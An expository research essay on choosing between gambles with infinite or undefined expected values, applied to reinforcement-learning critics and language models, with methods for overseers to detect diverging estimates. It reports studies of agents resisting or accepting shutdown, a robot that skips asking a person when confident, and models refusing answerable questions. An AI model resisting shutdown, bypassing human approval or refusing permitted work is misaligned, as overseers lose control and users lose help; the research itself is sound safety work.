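With a shared coin, every draw gives a difference of exactly 1, so a single play is enough to rank the two games. With separate coins, more plays don't make the ranking more reliable. If N is a power of two, each payoff has a 1/N chance of being at least 2N, which is enough to move the average of N differences by about 2. The chance that at least one of the 2N payoffs is that large is about 86%, whether N is a thousand or a million. For large N, the average difference is negative roughly 43% of the time, and the agent then chooses St Petersburg.

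Sorting the sampled payoffs before subtracting them, as Meacham does with the true distributions, doesn't change the total of the differences, because a finite sum doesn't depend on its order.

Shared draws are rarely available outside a simulator, and a simulator that reuses its draws carelessly can change the problem. In case D, such a simulator would use one set of tosses for both coins, which turns the choice into case C. The answer would still be Altadena, but the agent would have assumed, without argument, that it doesn't matter whether the games share a coin.

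### Learning whole distributions

To check for stochastic dominance, an agent needs to know each option's chance of reaching every payoff level. A critic that predicts a distribution of returns can estimate these chances, and *Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used such a critic to choose actions by second-order dominance, a looser test than the one used so far. For each of two options, the test plots the chance of falling at or below each payoff level, then adds up the area under the curve from the lowest payoff up. An option passes if its accumulated area is no larger than the other's at any payoff level.

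The looser test ranks more ordinary gambles, but it doesn't work for Pasadena and Altadena. Both games have infinite expected losses, so the areas being compared are infinite at every level. A network's finite approximation would produce finite areas, but their sizes would depend on where the approximation stops.

Altadena passes the stricter, first-order test, but that test is hard to apply to samples. Both games have a 2/3 chance of paying at least 1. If each game is played a thousand times with separate coins, Pasadena will reach that level more often than Altadena almost half the time, and Altadena would then fail a strict test. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls first-order dominance hard to enforce directly during learning, and penalises violations instead. That seems sensible, though an agent that tolerates small violations no longer follows the dominance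 rule exactly. There may also be no option that dominates all the others. *Beyond Expectations* (2024) discusses this problem and proposes a more general definition of the best option.

Tarsney's version of the rule also needs a distribution for the background payoff. If an option pays v₁ with probability p₁, v₂ with probability p₂ and so on, and the background has density β, the density of the total at x is

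p₁β(x − v₁) + p₂β(x − v₂) + …

A critic that lists payoffs and probabilities could calculate this easily. But the agent may learn nothing from its rewards about value elsewhere in the world, so a designer would have to supply β.

A critic can also represent a distribution by its quantiles, which are the payoffs at fixed positions when all payoffs are sorted from worst to best. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) trains a network this way and chooses actions by applying a utility function to the predicted distribution. Meacham's rule, which subtracts sorted payoffs, needs the same information.

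A list of quantiles cuts off any payoffs beyond its highest position. With 100 positions at 0.5%, 1.5% and so on up to 99.5%, the largest St Petersburg payoff on the list is 256, and the average of the list is about 9.5. More positions would give a higher average, so the game's estimated value depends on the size the designer chose for the network's output.

Robust averages make the cut-off explicit, but a higher cut-off requires more data. Suppose an agent estimates Pasadena's value from 10,000 plays, counting payoffs larger in size than the cut-off as zero. If it keeps payoffs up to toss 10, where the payoff is about 102 in size, the true truncated value is 0.646 and the typical sampling error is about 0.06. If it keeps payoffs up to toss 20, the true truncated value is 0.669, which is closer to ln 2, but the typical sampling error is 0.77, which is larger than the value.

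### The rules compared

In the table, "first" means that the rule ranks the option named first in the column heading higher. The table omits the theories of Ord and Goodsell because no program could supply the ultrafilter that their complete rankings require.

| Rule | A: St Petersburg or fixed sum | B: Petrograd or St Petersburg, same coin | C: Altadena or Pasadena, same coin | D: Altadena or Pasadena, different coins | E: Pasadena or nothing | F: Agnesi or nothing | What the system needs | Main failure |
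|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statewise dominance | first for sums up to 2, silent above | first | first | silent | silent | silent | payoffs matched by state | one bad state silences it |
| Stochastic dominance | first for sums up to 2, silent above | first | first | first | silent | silent | full payoff distributions | often silent; sampling noise upsets it |
| Colyvan's relative expectation | first | first | first | silent | silent | silent | shared draws | separate coins |
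| Weak expectation | first | silent | first | first | first | silent | very many plays, or known tails | can't compare two infinite values |
| Stable principal value | first | silent | first | first | first | tie | distributions and a rising, symmetric cut-off | can't compare two infinite values |
| Vallentyne and Lauwers | first | first | first | first | first | not covered | shared draws and very many plays | case B with separate coins |
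| Meacham | first | first | first | first | first | not covered | full quantiles and a rising cut-off | needs accurate tails |
| Cut 1/1,000 from each tail | first for sums up to about 10 | first | first | first | first | tie | quantiles and a threshold | the threshold sets the price |

For a system with a good simulator, shared draws are the easiest way to get cases B and C right. A system without one could use quantiles with the tails cut. This settles every case, but the system's designers should disclose that they chose a threshold.

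### When the rule is silent

An agent has to do something even when its rule doesn't rank the options. If it accepts every offer that the rule doesn't forbid, someone can exploit it. Suppose an agent that relies on stochastic dominance holds an Altadena ticket, and a trader makes three offers:

1. Give up the ticket for nothing. The rule is silent.
2. Take a free Pasadena ticket on the same coin. The rule is silent again.
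3. Pay 0.9 to exchange it for the Altadena ticket. This leaves the agent 0.1 better off in every state, so it must accept.

The agent has its original ticket back but is 0.9 poorer, and the trader can repeat the trades. If the agent picks at random when the rule doesn't settle the choice, it still loses money, only more slowly. It needs two offers on average to accept each of the first two trades, so it loses 0.9 about every five offers.

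Some philosophers take arguments like this to show that a rational agent must be able to compare every pair of options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes such an argument from Gustafsson, but also a choice rule from Petersen that protects agents with incomplete preferences from exploitation. As with Colyvan's rule, the agent can protect itself by remembering what it gave up. A policy whose only input is the current offer can't do this, so its designers would have to add past offers to the input. With that change, the risk of exploitation doesn't seem a strong reason to require the agent to rank every pair.

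An agent that keeps its current option whenever the rule doesn't rank the alternatives also stops the trader, because it refuses the first offer. But this default can be far too cautious. Suppose an agent with no ticket is offered the Pasadena game with a million units added to every payoff. The possible losses are still unbounded, so stochastic dominance doesn't rank playing against declining. The agent therefore declines, even though its chance of losing anything is about one in 50 million.

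A cautious agent might instead compare the options' fifth percentiles, the levels that their payoffs fall below only about 5% of the time. This also cuts off the tail of each distribution. The Pasadena game's fifth percentile is −4, so the agent declines it but accepts the version with a million added to every payoff. It would still refuse the version with 3 added, even though that version has an 11/12 chance of paying at least 1.

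There is some evidence that engineers can train agents to choose at random between options they don't rank. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues on agents meant to have no preference between runs of different lengths, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. The agents moved around a small grid collecting coins, and could press a button to make the run last longer. The measure of neutrality was

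−Σ P(length) · log₂ P(length).

With two possible lengths, the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice is 1 bit if it chooses each half the time and about 0.47 bits if it chooses one 90% of the time. The trained agents came close to the maximum entropy while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

Thorstad objects that this neutrality can greatly reduce an agent's reward. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 1,000, a neutral agent averages about 500, while an ordinary agent collects 1,000. Preventing resistance to shutdown may justify that loss, but it is a poor reason to choose at random in case D, where better rules give an answer.

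### Deferring to a person

Asking a person seems safer than any of these defaults, but an agent that maximises expected value won't always ask. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) builds on earlier work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot can carry out a plan, drop it, or ask a person, who then approves or stops it. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it has to learn what that is from the person's choices.

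Suppose the plan is worth either 10 or −10 to the person, dropping it is worth 0, and the person judges the plan correctly 90% of the time. A robot that is certain the plan is worth 10 expects 10 from acting and only 9 from asking, so it acts. A robot that considers the two values equally likely expects 0 from acting and ½ · 9 − ½ · 1 = 4 from asking, so it asks. Acting and asking break even when the robot's confidence in the plan equals the person's 90% accuracy, so the robot asks only if its confidence is lower.

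Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this. If people make mistakes, asking is never the best choice for a robot that has no uncertainty about their preferences. If asking carries any penalty, the same is true even when people make no mistakes. In 1,000 simulated problems, each with 30 noisy preferences to learn from, robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes asked, while a robot that used only its single best estimate never did.

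One argument for incomplete preferences concerns how robots learn. Suppose a person cares about two things, and plan X scores 4 and 1 on them while plan Y scores 1 and 4. If the person has to choose, they may pick X one day and Y the next. The robot then concludes that the person is an unreliable judge and has less reason to ask. Letting the person answer that neither plan is better avoids this. But the resulting theorem shows only that asking is never worse than both alternatives to asking when the person makes no mistakes, so the robot may ask but doesn't have to.

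A non-Archimedean utility ranks some considerations infinitely above others. Benavoli and colleagues want obeying a shutdown instruction to have this priority. If each task is worth 10 and obedience earns a bonus of 25, a robot will give up two tasks to obey but not three. An infinite bonus would fix that, but it would make every obedient plan worth infinity, so the robot couldn't tell good ones from bad ones, just as expected value can't be used to rank the Petrograd game above the St Petersburg game. They therefore give each plan a pair of numbers, one for obedience and one for the task, and compare the task numbers only when the obedience numbers are equal. A plan worth (1, 3) then beats one worth (0, 1,000,000).

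The claim that all three features are necessary seems too strong. A robot that puts obedience first will obey a shutdown instruction even if it is certain about everything else. And if the total value of its tasks always lies between −100 and 100, a finite bonus of 201 for obeying ranks outcomes the same way as strict priority when those outcomes are known for certain. Strict priority causes a problem when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences.

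Their account of when to ask also doesn't directly apply to undefined expectations. If the agent plans to play Pasadena and the person might approve, asking could lead to playing, so the expected value of asking is undefined too. The agent therefore needs a separate instruction to ask whenever its rule doesn't determine a choice. This would work well in case D, where a person can easily see that Altadena is better. In case E, the person may not know either, and the most sensible instruction may be to decline unless someone has approved the game in advance.

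### How language models choose

A language model may be able to explain a decision rule without following it. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how many dollars they would pay to play the St Petersburg game. At one setting for the randomness of their answers, 25 models gave finite bids, with a median of $20. At another, 26 did, with a median of $10. When the prompt asked them to calculate the expected value first, 23 still gave finite bids and 5 gave infinite ones. The researchers had excluded models that couldn't calculate the expected value, so most of the 28 could state that it was infinite but didn't bid accordingly.

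That isn't necessarily a mistake, since the prizes were in dollars and each extra dollar may matter less than the last. A more revealing version of the game stops after 20 tosses and pays 2²⁰ dollars if heads hasn't come up, so its expected value is exactly $21. Huang and colleagues classed 25 or 26 of the models as following the mathematics in this version, which nearly always meant bidding $21. Many models therefore violated statewise dominance by bidding more for the shortened game than for the full one, which never pays less and sometimes pays more.

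In another version, the player had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price. About half the models bid $100 per play, the most the player could afford. The average payoff over 100 plays is usually around $7, so a player who paid $100 each time would very probably lose most of the money.

Models do better with ordinary gambles. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took 99% of the gambles that had a higher expected value than a sure alternative and 3% of those with a lower one. When the expected values were equal, it gambled 28% of the time, and most of the other models also usually chose the sure option. This suggests they might decline Agnesi, though nobody tested them on it.

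Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for probabilities and decisions about medical tests, a hidden-role game and the results of social science experiments. The most capable models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions well, while weaker models were less consistent. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) similarly found that models accepted or declined contracts roughly rationally, given how likely they thought they were to succeed.

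Other results are less encouraging. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), models sometimes refused to answer even when a correct answer earned a point and a wrong one had no penalty. Yamin and colleagues found that, before training, small models often acted against the probabilities they had stated.

There is little evidence on how models handle infinite and undefined expectations. Huang and colleagues mostly switched off the models' extended reasoning and asked for a single number, and none of these studies included the Petrograd or Pasadena games. A simple test would be to ask a model whether the Altadena or Pasadena game is better when both use the same coin tosses, then give it an Altadena ticket and offer to exchange it for a Pasadena ticket as one step in a longer series of trades.

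## How overseers could detect the condition

When a value estimate looks implausible, an overseer needs to know whether the learner has made a mistake or the problem has no value to learn. The overseer can often tell from the rules of the problem. If rewards are bounded and discounted, every value exists, so an estimate that keeps growing must be wrong. Otherwise, the value may not exist, and past payoffs can make that more or less plausible but can't prove it.

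### Estimates that can't be right

The simplest check is to compare each estimate with the bound on discounted value. In the Atari experiments, that bound was ±100, so an overseer could tell that any estimate beyond it was wrong without knowing the true value. Van Hasselt and colleagues call estimates beyond the bound soft divergence. They looked for it by recording the largest estimate about every 50,000 to 100,000 frames of play.

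This check takes almost no compute and gives no false alarms, as long as the bound covers everything the critic counts as reward, such as the bonus soft actor-critic adds for varied actions. But many wrong estimates lie within the bound. Hussing and colleagues used a tighter comparison for tasks that last 1,000 steps, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1. If an agent earns a steady reward of c per step, its undiscounted return is 1,000c and its discounted value is about 100c, so estimates should average about a tenth of the return. If the return is 200, estimates should be near 20, and estimates near 90 would be suspicious even though they pass the bound check. The comparison is only rough when rewards are uneven or runs end early.

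Overseers need to check value estimates throughout training. When Hussing and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 32 updates per step, the estimates diverged at arbitrary times, not only near the start.

### Early warning from growth

A bound check detects an error only once it is large. In September 2026, Bu and colleagues reported a test of whether an estimate's early growth predicts how soon a run will fail. They did 612 training runs of soft actor-critic and a related method, TD3, on five simulated robot tasks, with 2 to 16 updates per step. Nearly all the critics were wide and unnormalised, which made divergence common enough to study.

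A guard stopped a run if the critic's squared error exceeded 100 million, if the average |Q| in a training batch exceeded a million, or if either was no longer a valid number. The error exceeded its limit first in 155 of the 157 runs the guard stopped, usually while |Q| was between 100,000 and 500,000.

The warning signal is the slope of log₁₀|Q| over the first 10,000 steps after a 5,000-step warm-up. A slope of 0.16 per 1,000 steps means |Q| grows about 40-fold over those 10,000 steps. Bu and colleagues tested the signal on two tasks where runs with identical settings had different outcomes depending on the random seed. Within 80,000 steps, the guard stopped 31 of 64 runs on the two-legged Walker2d and 11 of 32 on the four-legged Ant.

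The signal's concordance is the share of pairs of runs in which the guard stopped the run with faster early growth first. It was 0.78 on Walker2d and 0.98 on Ant, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The signal also came early enough that, in the Walker2d runs the guard stopped, |Q| still had to grow by a median factor of 122 after it was available.

Other measurements at step 15,000 can be compared by how often they rank a run that the guard later stopped above one that it didn't:

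| Measurement | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the log estimate | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Level of the log estimate | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Fall in the variety of the critic's features | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The level predicts about as well as the slope because the runs started at similar levels. Dormant units, which have stopped responding to inputs, gave no warning. Their scores are below 0.5 mainly because of how the researchers fitted the predictions. Without fitting, the scores are 0.53 and 0.43. On a running task, critics with more than three quarters of their units dormant kept learning, and the guard stopped none of them.

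Bu and colleagues then stopped runs whose early slope exceeded a threshold. On Walker2d runs that they hadn't used to set the threshold, the rule correctly stopped 22, wrongly stopped 6 and missed 9. Even with each wrongly stopped run counted as a loss of all 80,000 steps, the rule saved 9.9% of the computing, about a third of what perfect foresight would have saved.

The threshold is fragile, though. Lowering it by 5% turned the Walker2d saving into a loss, and the threshold for Ant would have stopped 57 of the 64 Walker2d runs. Setting a threshold took 64 complete runs, and the savings would make up for them only after about 584 more runs with the same settings. For TD3, the forecast was not clearly better than chance. In a separate check with networks and batches of ordinary size, the guard stopped none of 24 runs, so there was nothing to forecast.

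A more basic limitation is that the signal predicts when the guard will act, not whether the estimates are wrong. All 64 Walker2d runs passed an average |Q| of 10,000, more than 20 times a typical run's best return, so the critics that did not trigger the guard were almost certainly wrong too.

The same caution applies to layer normalisation. The guard stopped none of the 32 Walker2d runs with normalisation and 17 of the 32 without it. But a typical normalised run reached an average |Q| of about 5,200, with returns of about 90. Among the 15 pairs in which the guard stopped neither run, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without.

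It is also unclear whether fast growth is as irreversible as the title *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* implies. The guard ended every run it flagged, so nobody knows what would have happened next. In four Ant runs that the guard never stopped, the estimates peaked between about 8,000 and 70,000 and then fell more than tenfold, though in three of those runs they were rising again at the end.

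An agent can also fail without a useful warning from its critic. *ANCHOR* (2026) studied agents that learn first from a fixed dataset and then by acting. The second stage sometimes makes their performance collapse. The paper tested two measures based on how the critic compares the new policy's actions with the old policy's. The measures matched the collapses on some tasks but not on others, even though one used the fully trained critic, which is available only in hindsight.

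### Why a sample can't prove that a mean is missing

The average of a finite sample is always finite, even if the true mean is infinite or undefined. A rare enough outcome can also change the true mean without appearing in the sample.

Suppose a game has paid 10 on each of 1,000 plays. It may always pay 10, or it may pay 10 except for a one-in-a-million chance of a St Petersburg ticket, which makes its mean infinite. The second game would still have a 99.9% chance of producing only tens in 1,000 plays. A game with a finite mean can also look like one with an infinite mean. If the St Petersburg payoffs are capped at 2⁴⁰, the mean is 41, but the chance that a million plays would reveal the cap is less than one in a million. Any alarm that goes off for 90% of million-play samples from the uncapped game will therefore go off falsely for almost 90% of such samples from the capped game.

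Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved a result of this kind about the size of a mean. The lecture notes *uniformity topics* give a short proof. The result assumes that every possible distribution has a finite mean, that the mean could be any number, and that any mixture of two possible distributions is also possible. Under these assumptions, a test that wrongly rejects a mean of zero at most 5% of the time also correctly rejects it at most 5% of the time, whatever the true mean. An overseer could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. The capped game extends the argument to whether a mean exists.

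*A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) proves that a test can beat chance only if the two hypotheses stay a fixed distance apart after each is expanded to include all mixtures of its distributions and the limits of those mixtures. Finite-mean and infinite-mean games don't meet this condition, because capped St Petersburg games have finite means but come arbitrarily close to the uncapped game, whose mean is infinite, as the cap rises.

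An overseer can test the size of the mean when payoffs are bounded. Suppose every payoff lies between 0 and 1, and she wants to know whether the mean is at most 0.2 or at least 0.6. She can look at one payoff and raise an alarm with probability equal to that payoff. Her false alarm rate is then at most 0.2 and her detection rate at least 0.6. Larsson and colleagues prove that no other test of a single payoff has a smaller worst-case total error. But this test can't help her detect an undefined mean, because bounded payoffs always have a mean.

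### Warning signs in a sample

Overseers can still look for signs that a mean may be missing, or that the sample is too small to find it. Here are 16 made-up St Petersburg plays with typical frequencies:

2, 4, 2, 2, 8, 2, 4, 2, 16, 2, 2, 4, 2, 8, 4, 64

The running average is 3.25 after 8 plays and 4.27 after 15, then jumps to 8 on the 16th, which supplies half the total. When a mean exists, such jumps eventually die out, but that can take a very long time. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) points out that if the tail is only just light enough for the mean to be finite, nobody will ever observe that mean. In a St Petersburg simulation that the teaching site EconPort describes, the average more than doubled between 1,000 and 2,500 plays.

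Another sign is that the average depends on the cut-off. EconPort also gives the results of 2,048 games that Buffon had a child play. For each cut-off toss, the table treats longer games as paying zero and averages over all 2,048. For comparison, the last column does the same with the square root of each payoff, which has a true mean of about 2.41.

| Last toss counted | St Petersburg | Square-root game |
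|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.91 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 4.85 | 1.96 |
| 7 | 7.32 | 2.21 |
| 9 | 9.82 | 2.34 |

Every two extra tosses add about 2 or more to the St Petersburg average, but they add less and less to the average of the square-root game. The longest game lasted nine tosses, so we can't tell from the data whether the pattern continues beyond that.

The same check works on a critic that stores quantiles. Doubling the number of quantiles from 100 to 200 raises its St Petersburg average by about 1. When losses are also possible, overseers should move the cut-offs for gains and losses separately, since equal cut-offs would make the Agnesi game look like an ordinary game worth zero. The most useful alarm would probably go off when moving a cut-off changes which option the agent picks. That would often happen in case A but not in case C.

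Statisticians also estimate how fast the tail falls. If the chance of exceeding x falls roughly like 1/x^α, then α is the tail index. The mean is finite if α is above 1 and infinite if α is below 1. Expectations are undefined only if gains and losses both have infinite sums, so each side needs its own estimate. The usual one, the Hill estimator, uses the k largest payoffs, X₁ down to Xₖ:

estimated α = k / Σ (ln Xⱼ − ln Xₖ), summed over j = 1 to k.

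*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) explains that analysts plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a stretch where it is stable, typically with k between 1% and 5% of the sample. For the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the estimate settles at about 0.85, which suggests an infinite mean. Other data give no stable stretch, and *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) reports that some distributions are known for "Hill horror plots".

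The estimate is unreliable for the St Petersburg game. In Buffon's data, 39 games lasted at least seven tosses. The estimate is 2.81 with k = 39, which clearly suggests a finite mean, but 0.98 with k = 40, which suggests an infinite one. Both values of k are within the recommended range. This instability arises because the payoffs are all powers of two, which makes the tail fall in steps. Even with unlimited data, the estimate would keep moving between about 0.72 and 1.44.

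The tail formula in *Regularly log-periodic functions and some applications* (2017) implies that the true index is exactly 1, which doesn't settle whether the mean is finite. A game that pays 2ⁿ/n² also has an index of 1, but its mean is about 1.64. The Pasadena and Agnesi games have the same index, so this diagnostic is weakest for the games that matter most here. It would work better for the Aquila game, whose index is 1/2.

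Formal tests for a finite mean avoid Bahadur and Savage's result by assuming that the tail beyond the data is regular. *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality* (2020) proposes one that relies on standard limit laws for the largest values in a sample. According to *Tail probabilities of St. Petersburg sums, trimmed sums, and their limit* (2015), those laws don't hold for the St Petersburg game. *Measuring productivity dispersion* (2019) describes a test by Trapani that starts by assuming the mean is infinite and looks for evidence against it. That is a sensible default for a cautious overseer, but the test needs large samples.

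These diagnostics also work on learned rewards. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 model-written answers with a reward model and found that the Hill estimates didn't settle, which they read as no evidence of a heavy tail. But Buffon's data show that the estimates can also fail to settle when the mean is infinite. The rewards also looked roughly normal, and their upper tail appeared to fall faster than an exponential tail, which is better evidence that the tails are light.

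### Systems without a critic

A language model trained without a critic has no Q estimates to monitor. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends watching other measurements during training, such as the randomness of the model's word choices, the spread of its rewards and its divergence from the original model. It reports that in most failed runs, such measurements become abnormal 30 to 100 steps before the average reward visibly breaks. They can warn of a failing training run, but they wouldn't reveal that a gamble's expected value is undefined.

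Overseers can test whether listing a gamble's outcomes in a different order changes what the model will pay, which it shouldn't. One prompt could describe the Pasadena game by toss number, and another could list two gains before each loss. A model that adds up the terms in the order given would offer about 0.69 for the first and 1.04 for the second. Both prompts must make clear that the list never ends. A third prompt could replace the coin with a dart.

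A change in price might only mean that the model is sensitive to wording, so the test needs a control, such as a game that pays (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ · 1.5ⁿ, which has an expected value of about 0.43 in whatever order its terms are summed. If reordering changes the model's price for the Pasadena game but not for the control, the undefined expectation is the likely reason.

Yes-or-no offers are easier to analyse than bids, because a single infinite bid makes the average infinite. The share of offers that a model accepts lies between 0 and 1, so overseers can estimate it reliably. Suppose a model buys a Pasadena ticket for 0.90 in 60% of 200 independent trials under one description and in 45% of 200 trials under another. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

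Consistent answers are weaker evidence than inconsistent ones, because a model that remembers ln 2 from a textbook, or declines every strange gamble, will answer consistently without recognising that anything is undefined. Overseers could instead mix gambles that have expected values with gambles that don't and ask the model to pick out the ones it can't value, much as Yamin and colleagues did with missing costs.

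Overseers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this is becoming weaker evidence as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Researchers could also train a probe, a small classifier, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a gamble described to the model has an expected value. The probe might rely on something superficial, such as the word "Pasadena", so the training examples should come in closely matched pairs. For instance, a game that pays (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ · 2ⁿ/n has no expected value, while one that pays (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ · 2ⁿ/n² does. Researchers would then test the probe on new games in new wording. Even a very accurate probe would show only that the model's activity contains the information, so researchers would also have to alter that activity and see whether the model's choices change.

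No published study appears to have tried such a probe for undefined expectations, so its reliability is unknown. Bu and colleagues found that the share of dormant units, an internal measurement researchers often watch, didn't predict which runs would fail, which is a reason for caution.
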